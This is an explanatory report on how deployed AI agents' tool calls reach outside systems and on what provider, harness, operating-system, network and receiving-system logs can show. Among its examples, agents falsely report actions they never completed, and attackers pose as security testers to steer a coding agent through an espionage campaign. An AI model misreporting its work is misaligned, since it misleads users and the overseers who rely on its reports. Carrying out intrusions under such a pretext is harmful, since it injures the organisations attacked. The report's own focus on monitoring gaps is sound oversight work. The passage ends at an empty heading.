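# How the tool calls of deployed AI agents reach other systems, and how each route is monitored

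## How a model's output becomes an action in another system

An AI agent is a language model plus the software that lets it take actions over several steps. The deployer, the organisation or person that puts the agent to work, connects it to other systems, such as a payment service, a company's files, a mail server or someone else's website. Agents now issue refunds, fill in web forms, send emails and edit code.

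The model takes in text, and sometimes images, and generates output. Another program turns that output into an action, such as a refund or an email. Anyone who wants to know what an agent did therefore has several places to look. The most convenient is usually the provider API traffic, which consists of the requests sent to the model provider (the organisation that runs the model) and the responses that come back. An API, or application programming interface, is the set of requests that one program accepts from others. This traffic contains what the model asked for, but often not what happened next.

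### The agent loop

The program around the model, called the harness, sends the model its input, reads its output and carries out the actions specified there. A tool is any operation the harness offers the model, such as looking up an order or running a command. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists further duties for the harness, including deciding which tools the model may call, where to store state and when to stop.

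*How tool use works*, a developer documentation page from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The tool-use loop works as follows.

1. The harness sends the provider the conversation so far, with a list of the available tools and the arguments each one takes.
2. The model returns output, which is either a message for the user or a request for one or more tools.
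3. The harness reads the output and picks out the tool's name and arguments.
4. Some program performs the operation. It may be the harness, a program that the harness starts, or a remote service.
5. The harness adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back, and the loop repeats until the model stops requesting tools.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) shows one pass through this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The model outputs a request for the shell tool to run `cat README.md`, which prints a file. Codex runs the command on the user's machine, labels the printed text with the request's identifier, and queries the model again. A turn can contain hundreds of passes. It ends with a message such as "I added the file you asked for", but Bolin notes that the main output is often the changed code on the user's disk.

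The result of an action does not always reach the model. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) reports that production harnesses enforce step limits and timeouts, so a run can end after an action has started but before the model receives the result. Some tools also only acknowledge the request, and another program does the work later.

Step four works differently for a few tools, including web search and code execution, which run on Anthropic's own servers. One request from the harness may trigger several searches before any response arrives. Running tools on the provider's servers matters for monitoring because the provider then has a record of the execution as well as the request. For most tool use, the deployer's code runs the tool, and the provider learns only what that code sends back.

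### Request, execution and external effect

A model's output affects another system through three separate events. The model requests an action, a program executes it, and the outside system changes or returns data. The third event is the external effect. Reading data counts as an external effect even if the database stays the same, because a copy of the data, such as a customer list, has left it. Each event can occur without the one after it.

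Many of a model's requests are never carried out, often by design. Zhou and colleagues describe harnesses that pause before a consequential action until a person approves it. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that holds every outward-facing action in an "outbox" and releases the contents only if the task as a whole passes a check.

Agents sometimes report actions that did not happen. In one task in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), an agent tries to reply in a chat channel that a company shares with a customer, but the gateway that passes on its messages refuses the reply. The agent fails the task if it then claims to have posted it. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user reports, classed 679 cases, or 10.3%, as ones where the agent misstated what it had done. Because these are complaints, the figure does not give a rate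 for agents in general. *trajectory-judge* (2026), which tests agents at a simulated refund desk, notes that a false assurance affects only the customer. An agent's statement that it issued a refund is separate from the request, the execution and the effect, so a monitor that accepts it as proof of any of them will sometimes be wrong.

A tool call can also run before the model requests it, because some harnesses save time by guessing the next call. *Optimizing Agentic Language Model Inference via Speculative Tool Calls* (2025) describes a harness that sends the same prompt to the main model and to a much smaller, faster one. When the small model returns a tool call, the harness starts running it and keeps the result in case the main model requests the same call. If the main model never does, the harness has still sent the call. *Ghost Tool Calls* (2026) treats such abandoned calls as a privacy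 problem. They are also a monitoring problem, because the main model's output contains no matching request.

The command that runs may also differ from the one the model requested. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts five hops between a requested command and the program that receives it, and each hop re-reads the text and may alter it. For example, `console.log("test")` can arrive as `console.log(test)`, which means something else. The study examined 47,828 shell calls that six developers' coding agents had made on Windows. Claude Code's Bash tool changed 12.0% of the calls that carried code, escape sequences or long text. When the change affected backslashes, the wrong action ran without any reported error in 80.7% of cases. The 12.0% figure covers only the kinds of call most exposed to the problem, and all six developers worked at one company, so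 it is not a general error rate. The transcript of a run usually contains the text the agent sent and the result that came back, and neither necessarily shows that the command changed in between.

An agent's action can execute properly and still achieve nothing in the outside system. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that clicked the Pay button on a travel site and announced that a payment confirmation had appeared, when none had. After another click, the browser still displayed the payment page, but the agent claimed to see the reservation and created real calendar events from details it had never observed. The clicks had executed, but there was no evidence of a booking. A technical success code does not prove that the action worked either. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) states that HTTP 200, a web server's standard reply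 that a request went through, "is not correctness evidence" for an agent's work.

The awkward case is the reverse, where the effect occurs and the confirmation goes missing. Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, sets it out formally. Suppose a payment request reaches the server and the server completes it, but the network drops the reply. The agent observes a timeout. It would observe the same timeout if the payment had failed:

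O(committed) = O(not committed)

O is what the agent can observe in each state. The agent should leave the payment alone in one state and retry it in the other. A more capable model can guess better which state it is in, but reasoning can't recover information the model never received.

*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes what can happen when software wrongly guesses whether a call took effect. If the software repeats the call, it may pay an invoice twice. If it assumes the call succeeded, it may close an order that nobody has paid for. If it issues a refund as a precaution, it may refund a payment that never took place. The paper's notation separates the attempt, the effect and the observation, and an observation can be "confirmed", "failed" or "unknown". "Unknown" describes the software's information, since the invoice itself is either paid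 or unpaid.

Tools that let an agent safely repeat a call or check whether an earlier one took effect would help, but few advertise these features. Trofimov and Novikov surveyed 98,291 tools available through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools that other parties supply. The standard's descriptive labels include a hint that repeating a call is safe, but none for how to look up whether an earlier call took effect. Individual tools may well offer such a lookup, but the agent's developer has to check each one.

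In the sense used for monitoring, an external effect is what happens in the outside system. Chen and colleagues instead count it from the moment the action goes out to a service, a person or a network address. That moment is right for a system meant to stop bad actions before they leave, but too early for a record of what happened, because the receiving service may still reject the action.

### Four channels

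A channel is a route that lets an agent read or change a system outside the model through the model's output. Four channels account for most of what agents do in business and software work.

Native function calls are the simplest route. The model outputs a structured request, in the provider's API format, that names a tool and gives its arguments. The harness passes the arguments to code that carries out the request.

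Orchestration frameworks are software libraries or services for building harnesses. They manage steps, tools, memory, retries and the division of work among several agents. A framework can act without a new decision by the model. For example, it may repeat a failed call, save the state of a task, or pass a case from one agent to another because a developer wrote a rule for it.

In browser automation, software controls a web browser, either by sending commands to the page or by using screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. Deployers use it when a website offers no suitable API. The resulting traffic looks much like an ordinary visit to the website.

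A queue holds messages or jobs that one program leaves for another to process later. The agent's part ends when it adds a message to the queue. The program that processes the message may run minutes or days later, on a different machine, with no model involved.

A single action can pass through several of these channels. Anthropic publishes ready-made tool definitions for controlling a desktop and a browser, so a click on a web page can begin as a native function call. The test harness in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) has more layers. It offers the model 14 desktop actions as tools, and an MCP server passes each call to an API on a virtual machine, which moves the pointer. If the model clicks a "Confirm" button, the effect occurs in the website operator's database. A function call can also place a message in a queue.

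A model's request can take effect several systems away from where the model makes it. A log of function calls would list "click at these coordinates" and "refund this order" as the same kind of entry. The refund entry names the action, but a reader can't tell what the click did without knowing what was on the screen.

### Five monitoring points

A monitoring point is a place where somebody can record or check an agent's actions. Chen and colleagues describe each monitoring mechanism as capturing only a projection, or partial view, of the full history. If a harmful history and a harmless one produce the same view, the mechanism cannot distinguish them. No setting or better classifier at that point can fix this, because the missing facts have to come from somewhere else.

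The provider's log holds the model's requests and whatever results the harness returned, but it may contain less than a deployer expects. Bolin notes that Codex can send its requests to any compatible endpoint, not only OpenAI's, and that some OpenAI customers have opted out of data retention.

The harness or framework can record much more. Zhou and colleagues list model calls, tool calls, memory reads and writes, and decision branches. But these records may be split across logs. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system in which each agent writes its own log, so following one request across agents requires joining the logs.

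A monitor at the operating-system level can record the programs that start, the files they open and the connections they make, regardless of what the harness logged. It covers only the machine it runs on, and the low-level events it records rarely show why they happened. In *AgentSight*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) observed that existing tools captured either an agent's prompts or its system-level actions and could not connect the two. They built a monitor that captures both on the same machine and tries to match them.

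The network yields destinations, times and volumes of traffic. Encryption hides the contents unless the deployer arranges to decrypt them.

The last record is the receiving system's own, such as the payment company's ledger or the courier's list of bookings. It is the best evidence of the external effect, but it usually belongs to someone else and may not clearly identify the effect's origin. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, stress that the actor choosing an action, the user who asked for the task, the software holding the credentials and the service receiving the request may all be distinct. A ledger that records only the credential cannot show which agent used it or why. Coverage is the share of external effects for which a monitored record identifies both the effect and its origin, so a ledger entry that identifies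 only the effect is not enough by itself.

### A late parcel

In a hypothetical case, a customer tells an online retailer that her parcel hasn't arrived. The retailer's agent looks up the order, and its model outputs a function call to refund the delivery charge. The harness then uses the retailer's credentials to send the refund request to a payment company.

The parcel still has to reach her, so the framework hands that part of the case to a second agent, which has its own instructions and tools. The courier has no API for small customers, so the second agent opens the courier's website in a browser, fills in the form with clicks and keystrokes, and books a new delivery for Wednesday. Meanwhile the first agent writes an apology and places it in a queue. A separate mail program sends it at eight the next morning, the day after both agents finished their work.

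The hand-over changes nothing outside the retailer, but it determines which agent makes the booking and with which permissions. The table assumes that both agents and the browser run on one server, that the mail program runs on another, and that the retailer does not decrypt its network traffic.

| Monitoring point | Refund | Hand-over | Courier booking | Apology email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's log | The request, and any result the harness returns | Two separate conversations; the hand-over itself only if a function call starts it | Requests to click and type, and any screenshots the harness returns | The request to queue it, not the sending |
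| Harness or framework log | The request, the execution and the payment company's reply | The hand-over itself | Browser actions and the pages that follow | Its entry into the queue, not the sending |
| Operating system of the agents' server | A connection by the agent's program | Probably nothing distinct | The browser's files and connections, not the meaning of a click | A connection to the queue, not the sending |
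| Network | Contact with the payment company, contents hidden | Nothing distinct | Contact with the courier's website, contents hidden | Contact with the queue on Tuesday and a mail server on Wednesday |
| Receiving system | The refund | No outside system involved | The booking | The message's arrival at the customer's mail server |

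## Native function calls through a model provider's API

Of the four channels, native function calls leave the provider with the clearest record, because both the request and the result normally pass through its API as labelled data. The delivery-charge refund in the late-parcel case is an example.

### One refund, step by step

The harness must first describe the refund tool to the model. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, a tool definition has a name, a description of when and how to use the tool, and a schema listing the arguments and their types. The refund schema might require an order number, an amount and a currency. The definition does not include the tool's code. According to Anthropic, Claude receives only the schema and, later, the result. Anyone reading the provider's traffic can't see the code either. If the retailer's refund code also closes the customer's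 complaint, the definition doesn't have to mention it.

The harness sends the definition along with the customer's message. Anthropic's API returns calls in JSON, a common way of writing named fields as text, and the refund call would look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "tool_use",
  "id": "toolu_refund_01",
  "name": "refund_delivery_charge",
  "input": { "order_id": "48213", "amount": 4.99, "currency": "GBP" }
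}
```

The harness finds the refund code by the tool's name and passes it the three arguments. The code contacts the payment company, and the harness then reports the outcome:

```json
{
  "type": "tool_result",
  "tool_use_id": "toolu_refund_01",
  "content": "Refund accepted"
}
```

The next request to the provider contains this result and the conversation so far. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the identifier matches the result to its call, which matters once a conversation contains dozens of calls.

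OpenAI's API follows the same cycle with different labels. The call has the type `function_call` and an identifier named `call_id`, and the harness returns the result as a `function_call_output`. Instead of resending the conversation, the harness can continue from a response that OpenAI has stored by citing its identifier. A monitor that inspects each request on its own may then find only the result, such as "Refund accepted", and two identifiers.

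OpenAI offers a "strict" mode that makes the arguments fit the schema, and recommends that developers always turn it on. Strict mode checks only the form of the arguments, so an order number that belongs to another customer will pass if it has the right type. OpenAI also supports custom tools, which accept free text with no schema. One of its examples is a tool that runs whatever Python program the model writes. The log entry for such a call contains the whole program, and anyone reading it has to work out what the program would do.

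OpenAI gives developers two pieces of good advice that make the provider's log less informative. The first is not to make the model fill in arguments that their code already has. For example, if the harness knows the order number, it can offer the model a `submit_refund` function with no arguments and add the number itself. The model then can't refund the wrong order, but the logged call no longer identifies the order, though the number may appear elsewhere in the conversation. The second is to merge functions that always run in sequence, so one logged call then represents two operations.

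A deployer can also force the model to call a particular function. The resulting call looks like any other, although the deployer chose the function and the model only filled in the arguments. The setting is part of the request, so the provider can identify forced calls if it keeps the request as well as the response.

### Tools that run on the provider's servers

When the provider runs a tool itself, the deployer learns what happened from the response. In the format that Anthropic's *Server tools* describes, the call appears in a `server_tool_use` block with an identifier that begins `srvtoolu_`, and the result normally follows in the same response. A monitor can use the prefix to distinguish these calls from those the harness must run.

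But a call block doesn't always mean the tool has run. Suppose the model calls Anthropic's web fetch tool and one of the retailer's own tools at the same time. Anthropic returns both calls without fetching anything, waits for the harness to send back the result of the retailer's tool, and only then fetches the page. According to Anthropic's documentation, the only sign that the fetch call is still waiting is that it has no matching result. If the harness crashes before sending the retailer's result, the log contains a call for a fetch that never happened. A monitor should therefore count a provider-run call as executed only when it finds the result, which may arrive one response later.

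A provider that runs the tool can also enforce limits on it. Anthropic's web search and web fetch tools both accept a list of allowed or blocked domains. Web search also accepts entries for part of a site, such as `example.com/blog`, but web fetch matches whole domains only, so adding that entry to its blocked list would not stop it from fetching the blog.

A tool's name doesn't show whether the model provider or the deployer runs it. Anthropic publishes definitions for tools that run shell commands and edit files, but the deployer's harness executes them. Anthropic's *Tool reference* lists where each tool runs. OpenAI's tools also differ in where they run. According to the documentation of Symfony, a web application framework, OpenAI's API handles web search, while the developer's application runs the commands for the "local shell" tool.

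With a remote connector, the provider's servers call tools that another organisation operates, usually through the Model Context Protocol. Symfony's example gives OpenAI the address of a remote server and sets the approval requirement to "never". The deployer's harness takes no part in such a call, so a monitor in the harness has no record of it except what the provider's response includes. The provider knows only what it sent and what came back.

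### Parallel calls and calls from model-written code

A model can return several calls in one response, each with its own identifier, and OpenAI advises developers to assume that it will. The harness can run the calls one after another or all at once, and this choice can change the outcome. Suppose the model requests a refund and a cancellation together, and the payment company refuses refunds on cancelled orders. The refund succeeds only if the harness runs it before the cancellation. The harness returns both results in the same request, so the provider's log may not show which call ran first. A developer can set OpenAI's API to allow at most one call per response, which fixes the order of the calls but increases the number of requests.

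Models can also write a program that makes the calls. Each direct call requires another pass through the model, and Anthropic cites the build-up of intermediate results as a reason to let code make the calls instead. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* describes checking 20 employees' expenses against their budgets. A model that calls the tool directly makes 20 requests and takes in thousands of expense lines. It can instead write one script that does all 20 lookups and returns only the names of employees who overspent.

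On Anthropic's servers, this works as follows.

1. The model writes a Python program, and Anthropic starts running it in a container, an isolated environment for running code.
2. When the program reaches a call to one of the deployer's tools, it pauses, and the API sends the call to the harness.
3. The harness runs the tool and returns the result.
4. The result goes to the paused program, which continues until it needs another tool or finishes.
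5. The model receives only the program's final output.

The intermediate results pass through the provider's API but never enter the model's context, which is the input the model uses to generate its next output. A monitor that reads all the API traffic can check the expense lines, but one that reads only the context has just the script and a list of names, so it can't tell whether the script dropped an employee by mistake.

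Anthropic labels each of these calls with the identifier of the program that made it. OpenAI's version uses JavaScript and labels calls in a similar way. According to OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling*, the program has no direct network access and can affect external systems only through the tools in the request. This restriction makes the program easier to monitor.

Retries can make it unclear from the log how many times an action was carried out. If the harness takes longer than about four minutes to return a result, the call fails inside Anthropic's container with a timeout error, and Claude typically tries again. If the tool issues refunds and the payment company is slow, the log would contain two calls and a timeout whether the company issued zero, one or two refunds. The timeout is also easy to overlook. In Anthropic's sample response for this error, the return code is 0, which usually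 means a program finished without error, and the timeout appears only in the error text.

OpenAI recommends direct calls by default for writes and for actions that need approval. It also tells developers to make functions idempotent where possible, so that a repeated call has no further effect. For example, a refund function can check whether it has already refunded the order.

Cost may keep many refunds out of programs anyway. Anthropic reports that programmatic calling typically saves 20 to 40 percent of tokens, the pieces of text that models process and providers charge for, on requests that define 10 to 49 tools. On τ²-bench, a test that includes retail customer service, it left scores unchanged and cost about 8 percent more, because each turn involved only one or two calls in sequence. These measurements, all Anthropic's own, suggest that bulk lookups will move into programs sooner than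 single refunds will.

Some deployers run the model's code on their own machines, which affects monitoring much more. Anthropic describes a setup in which the harness gives the model one code-execution tool, and the functions the code can call are on the same machine. The provider's traffic then contains the program and any output the harness returns, but no separate entry for each function call. A program that loops over a list of late orders could issue forty refunds in one logged call. If it reads the list from the retailer's database, nobody could tell how many refunds it issued from the program alone.

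### What the provider's log can establish

A complete provider log can show which call the model produced, with which arguments and for which account, and what result the harness later sent back. For example, if the payment company refunded £499 but the logged call specified £4.99, the error came after the model's output.

It is much weaker evidence of what happened in between. Suppose the log contains the refund call and the result "Refund accepted". Each of these histories could have produced exactly those entries:

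- The refund code ran once, and the customer received £4.99.
- The code timed out, retried without reporting it, and refunded the charge twice.
- The code converted pounds to pence twice and refunded £499.
- The payment company accepted the request and rejected it an hour later.
- A developer was testing the agent, and the code returned a fixed phrase without contacting anyone.

Anthropic's guide to server tools includes a sample program in which the model calls a tool to run `uname -a`, a command that prints details of the operating system. Instead of running the command, the program returns a fixed line describing a Linux machine, and a comment marks where the developer should put the real tool. A provider that received this result could not tell it from a real one. The sample isn't meant to deceive anyone, but a deployer who wanted to deceive the provider could send a made-up result just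 as easily.

Counting calls can also overstate how many actions were completed. If a call lacks a required argument and the harness returns an error, Claude will correct the call and try again two or three times, so three refund calls in the log may mean only one refund. The harness can mark a failed result with an `is_error` field, but the field is optional, and what counts as an error depends on the harness.

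The deployer can make the provider's log more useful by changing what the tool returns. If the tool returned the payment company's refund number and the amount the company recorded, instead of "Refund accepted", an auditor could check them against that company's ledger. The log alone would still not prove the refund.

### Two cases of monitoring by the provider

Provider-side monitoring can still catch serious misuse. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the company detected suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and, after investigating, attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002. The group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and some of the attempts succeeded. *Anthropic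 Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary of the report by the law firm Paul, Weiss, gives Anthropic's estimate that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation by itself. Anthropic banned the accounts and, as The Hacker News (2025) reported, introduced measures to flag similar attacks.

As the provider, Anthropic was well placed to notice this campaign because the model's part in the attacks on all 30 organisations went through its service. Each target had records of its own systems, where one intrusion might look unrelated to the others. The attackers were the deployers, so they were not going to share their harness logs.

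The attackers had told Claude that they worked for a cybersecurity firm and were carrying out defensive tests. Real security testers make many of the same requests, and a provider can't prove from the traffic alone who is making them. It also can't confirm from the traffic that an intrusion worked, since the attackers' own software supplied the results. The main account of Anthropic's success in detecting the campaign is its own, and one detected campaign is little evidence of how many others it missed. Anthropic has continued to track such groups. Malpedia, a catalogue of malware and reports about it, tags Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report with more than thirty group labels.

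OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave limited internal access to a model trained for long-running tasks. OpenAI paused access after the model failed in ways that evaluations before deployment had not captured. Before restoring limited access, it built new evaluations from these failures, worked further on the model's alignment, gave users more visibility and control, and added trajectory-level monitoring, which covers the whole sequence of steps in a run.

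OpenAI's explanation is that a persistent model has more opportunities to take unwanted actions. Another reason to monitor whole runs is that harmful steps can look harmless one at a time. An agent might read a file of passwords to fix a login problem and, fifty calls later, upload a folder that contains a copy. Each call could pass a check on its own. OpenAI was both provider and deployer here, so in principle it could combine its API logs with records from the harness. A provider that sells access to another company usually can't, so the case is better evidence for monitoring complete runs than for relying on the provider's log.

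*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms that providers and others can use for monitoring, verification and enforcement once a model is deployed. It found that the underlying technology for 15 of them was already in commercial production, but that this readiness holds only if the deployer cooperates and the user has low to medium capability. It rated no mechanism as adequate against a highly capable state. Anthropic did catch a state-sponsored group, but only after the group had broken into some of its targets, so the case doesn't really contradict the rating. Ansari assigned the ratings himself, and a second rater who checked seven of them agreed exactly on five. The ratings draw on evidence from commercial providers, and Ansari treats models that run on a deployer's own hardware as a limit on their coverage. A model that runs entirely on that hardware may have no outside provider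 to keep a log.

### Do returned results make the provider's log sufficient?

One argument for relying on the provider's log anyway is that it records everything the agent did. The model needs the result of each call to choose its next step, and that result has to pass through the provider to reach the model.

The argument is fairly strong for reads, because the retailer has its own reasons to return accurate data. If the harness returned false order details, the agent would give customers wrong answers, and the retailer would probably notice. The argument is weaker for writes, because an agent that receives "Refund accepted" can continue whether or not the customer has received her money.

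To cover writes as well, the argument needs four conditions:

1. Every execution begins with its own call in the provider's log.
2. The harness returns a result for every execution.
3. The result matches what happened in the outside system.
4. The provider keeps the record, and somebody examines it.

The first condition fails when one logged call leads to forty refunds. It also fails when the harness retries a call on its own, or when it runs speculative calls before the main model has requested anything, as some harnesses do.

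The second condition fails whenever the deployer doesn't need the result. An older version of Anthropic's *Tool use (function calling)* documentation described running the tool and returning its result as optional, because the request alone was enough for some workflows. A retailer could have a model read each complaint and output a refund call, which another program executes after the conversation has ended. The provider would never learn whether the refund was made. Even when the conversation continues, Anthropic's format allows an empty result, which lets the agent proceed but provides no evidence of a refund.

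The five histories above show how the third condition fails. The problem grows with time, because a result that was accurate when the harness sent it can be wrong an hour later. This happens routinely with queued messages.

Whether the fourth condition holds depends partly on the deployer's contract and settings. Some customers use zero data retention, under which the provider generally does not store requests and responses after answering. Anthropic's basic web search and web fetch tools are eligible for it, but its programmatic tool calling is not, and Anthropic keeps data from the containers for up to 30 days. OpenAI's programmatic calling can work with zero data retention. Two retailers with nearly identical agents may therefore leave very different records. If a retailer uses several model providers, each provider holds only part of the record.

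A careful deployer could satisfy most of these conditions by using one provider that retains the logs, allowing only direct calls, switching off automatic retries in the harness, and having every tool return the outside system's own reference number. The provider's log would then be a good record of the agent's function calls. But the provider can't confirm any of the harness settings from its own traffic, because a harness that retries silently sends it the same messages as one that doesn't. Anyone relying on the log has to inspect the harness too.

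## Actions carried out by orchestration frameworks

Many deployers build the harness with an orchestration framework instead of writing it from scratch. The framework's code runs between the model's response and the next request, usually on the deployer's own servers. It can charge a card, retry a failed refund or start another agent, and the provider's log may contain no entry for these actions.

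### Between two model calls

OpenAI's Agents SDK, a kit for building agents in Python or TypeScript, adds hand-offs to the usual agent loop. According to OpenAI's *Running agents*, the model can pass the work to another specialist agent, and the SDK then continues with that agent. A turn limit or a request for human approval can interrupt the loop before the model gives its final answer.

LangGraph, a framework from LangChain, gives the developer more control over the order of steps. The developer lays out the application as a graph, in which each node is a function that performs one step and each edge leads to the next step. Some nodes call a model and others run ordinary code. In an example from LangChain, an edge leads from a step that reserves stock to a step that charges the customer, with no model call between them.

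Frameworks also store the agent's memory. The Agents SDK can keep a conversation in the deployer's application, in a database the deployer controls, or on OpenAI's servers. LangGraph saves a checkpoint, a snapshot of the task's state, each time a round of steps finishes, and can resume from a checkpoint after a crash. LangChain warns that a resumed workflow replays everything from an earlier starting point instead of continuing from the line of code where it stopped. Developers therefore have to wrap operations such as API calls in a way that lets the framework skip the finished ones.

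Retries are the framework feature that matters most for payments. A developer can attach a retry policy to any LangGraph node, and LangChain's *Fault tolerance* explains that each retry runs the node's whole function again. By default, the policy allows three attempts in total and waits about half a second before the first retry. A step that exceeds its time limit triggers a retry by default, but errors that usually come from faulty code, such as a value of the wrong type, don't.

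If every attempt fails, the framework can call an error handler, a function that cleans up after the failure. In one of LangChain's examples, a `refund_payment` function runs if `charge_payment` keeps failing. The developer wrote the refund into the graph, so it doesn't require a tool call from a model.

Operators can add further actions through hooks, which Zhou and colleagues describe as custom code attached to events such as a tool call or a file write. The retailer might use a hook to post in a staff chat channel whenever an agent issues a refund. The post is an external effect of the agent's work, but the model's output contains no request for it.

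### Actions parsed from plain text

An agent can also act without a native function call. The oldest widely used method comes from ReAct ("reasoning and acting"), which Yao and colleagues introduced in 2022, before model providers offered function calls. The prompt contains worked examples in which written reasoning alternates with short commands, and the model continues in the same format. One of the original commands, `search[...]`, looked up a Wikipedia page.

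A refund agent built this way would describe the refund command in its prompt, and the model might write:

```
Thought: The parcel is late, so I should refund the delivery charge.
Action: refund_delivery_charge[48213, 4.99]
```

The framework then does the following.

1. It stops the model's output after the action line, so that the model doesn't go on to invent a result.
2. A parser looks for a line that begins with "Action:" and takes the command's name from before the bracket and the arguments from inside it.
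3. The framework runs the refund code with those arguments.
4. It adds a line such as "Observation: Refund accepted" to the text and sends everything back to the model.

The provider's log contains all this text but no tool definition, call identifier or labelled result, so a monitor that counts function calls would count none. A monitor that searches the text could find the refund if it were built for the format, but every developer can choose a different one. Zhou and colleagues call such arrangements "prompt-plus-parser integrations" and note that they don't transfer well between systems.

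The provider also doesn't have the parser, which determines what action the model's text triggers. Suppose a customer copies an action line into her complaint and the model quotes it in a summary. A carelessly written parser would execute the quotation. Another parser might strip everything except digits from the amount and refund £499 instead of £4.99. In both cases, the provider would have to guess the outcome from the text, which may trigger an action in one deployment but not in another.

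*Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how to run and maintain agent systems, states that most existing agents follow ReAct. This is much better evidence that agents use ReAct's cycle of reasoning, acting and observing than that they use its text format, because an agent can follow the same cycle with native function calls.

### Code as the action

Some frameworks ask the model to answer with a program, then extract it from the message and run it. Providers also offer programmatic tool calling, but with these frameworks the program arrives as ordinary text, and the deployer decides where it runs and what it can reach.

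Suppose the retailer's agent has one declared tool, `get_order`, and a customer-service manager asks it to rebook three lost parcels. The model writes:

```python
import requests

for order_id in ["48213", "48219", "48230"]:
    order = get_order(order_id)
    requests.post(COURIER_URL, json={"parcel": order.parcel,
                                     "action": "redeliver"})
```

The program calls `get_order` three times, and the framework can record each call because it supplied the function. The program makes the three bookings through `requests`, a general-purpose Python library for web traffic. If the framework records only calls to its declared tools, its log will list three lookups and no bookings. Anyone who assumed the tool list covered everything the agent could do would conclude that it could only read orders.

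An error partway through a program can lead the model to repeat actions that already succeeded. If the connection drops during the second booking, the program stops and the framework returns the error message to the model. The model may write a corrected program that starts again from the first order, and the courier then receives a second request to redeliver parcel 48213. The provider's log contains both programs, but a reader has to work out how far the first one got before it failed.

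A network restriction like the one in OpenAI's hosted version would force each booking through a declared tool, where the framework can record it. A deployer who runs the code on an ordinary server has to set up that restriction.

### Workflow steps that follow a model's answer

The model may also have no tools at all. In this version of the retailer's system, the prompt asks it to classify each complaint as "late", "damaged" or "other", and it answers with one word. The developer's code does the rest:

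```python
if answer == "late" and order.delivery_charge <= 10:
    refund(order.id, order.delivery_charge)
    send_template("late_parcel_apology", order.customer)
```

The answer "late" now triggers a refund and an email. The provider's log contains only the complaint and the one-word answer, just as it would if a researcher were sorting old complaints for a report. If the developer raises the refund limit from £10 to £100, the same answer will trigger larger refunds, but the provider's traffic will look the same.

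Wang and colleagues print sample logs from a similar refund workflow. One agent checks the retailer's policy and returns an answer with the fields `eligible`, `reason` and `amount`. The next step calls the refund API, which rejects the request because it requires a field named `refund_reason_code`. The answer approved a refund of 1,299, but no money moved. Someone who saw only that answer would probably have recorded a refund.

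Of the three methods, workflow steps give the provider the least information. Text-parsed actions and code describe the intended operation somewhere in the output, but a workflow step's operation is in the deployer's program. A monitor therefore needs the version of that program that was running at the time.

### The Model Context Protocol

Agents that use native function calls often reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project's announcement of its July 2026 version, reports close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits. That figure includes automated downloads and repeat installations, so it does not show how many people use the protocol.

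The protocol has three participants. The host, which corresponds to the harness, is the application that contains the agent. The tool server offers the tools. The client is a component inside the host that handles the connection to a server. One host can run several clients, according to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026).

Suppose the retailer's payment company runs a tool server with a refund tool. A refund would then proceed as follows.

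1. The client asks the server for its tools with a `tools/list` message.
2. The server returns each tool's name, its description and a schema for its arguments.
3. The host converts these definitions into the model provider's format and sends them to the model with the conversation.
4. The model returns a native function call for the refund tool.
5. The client sends the server a `tools/call` message with the tool's name and arguments.
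6. The server issues the refund and returns a result, with a flag that marks whether an error occurred.
7. The host puts the result into its next request to the model.

The provider takes part only when the host sends something to the model or receives its output, in steps 3, 4 and 7. Messages to and from the tool server pass directly between the retailer and the payment company. The protocol does not specify how the host uses the model, so the host can shorten a result before sending it to the provider, or withhold it. If the tool server runs on the same machine as the host, its messages may not cross a network.

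One exception is a remote connector, where the provider's servers act as the client. Another is OpenAI's Agents API, in which OpenAI runs the harness, including coordinating several agents and supporting tool servers. A deployer who uses this API gives OpenAI a much fuller record, although the tools may still run on the deployer's machines.

The traffic between client and server doesn't always match the model's calls one to one. *Tools* (2026), part of the Model Context Protocol specification, lets a server respond to a call by requesting more input, such as a user name or a confirmation. The client collects the input and sends the call again under a new identifier. A monitor on this traffic would record two `tools/call` messages for one request by the model, and the user's answer may never reach the provider. Errors can also be missing from the provider's log. The specification recommends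 that clients pass a tool's own errors, such as an invalid date, to the model, but makes it optional to pass on protocol errors, such as a call to a tool that doesn't exist.

Two servers can each offer a tool called `search`, so the specification advises hosts to tell them apart, for example by adding a prefix. The name in the provider's log may then differ from the name the server received.

The July 2026 version makes one kind of monitoring easier. Each web request must now carry the tool's name in a header, a labelled line that precedes the message:

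```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: create_refund
```

A gateway, a program that relays the deployer's traffic, can use these header lines to count, block or record refunds without reading the rest of the message, if it can decrypt the connection. A tool's developer can also have some arguments copied into headers. The rules allow whole numbers but not decimals, so a refund of £4.99 could appear there only if the amount were given as 499 pence. They also advise against copying personal data, so a log of headers alone may not identify the customer.

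The same version removes the session identifier that used to accompany every request after the first (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Gateways that grouped an agent's calls by that identifier now need another way to group them. The release also deprecates the protocol's logging feature. The feature will keep working for at least a year, but new software shouldn't adopt it.

### Gaps in the provider's log

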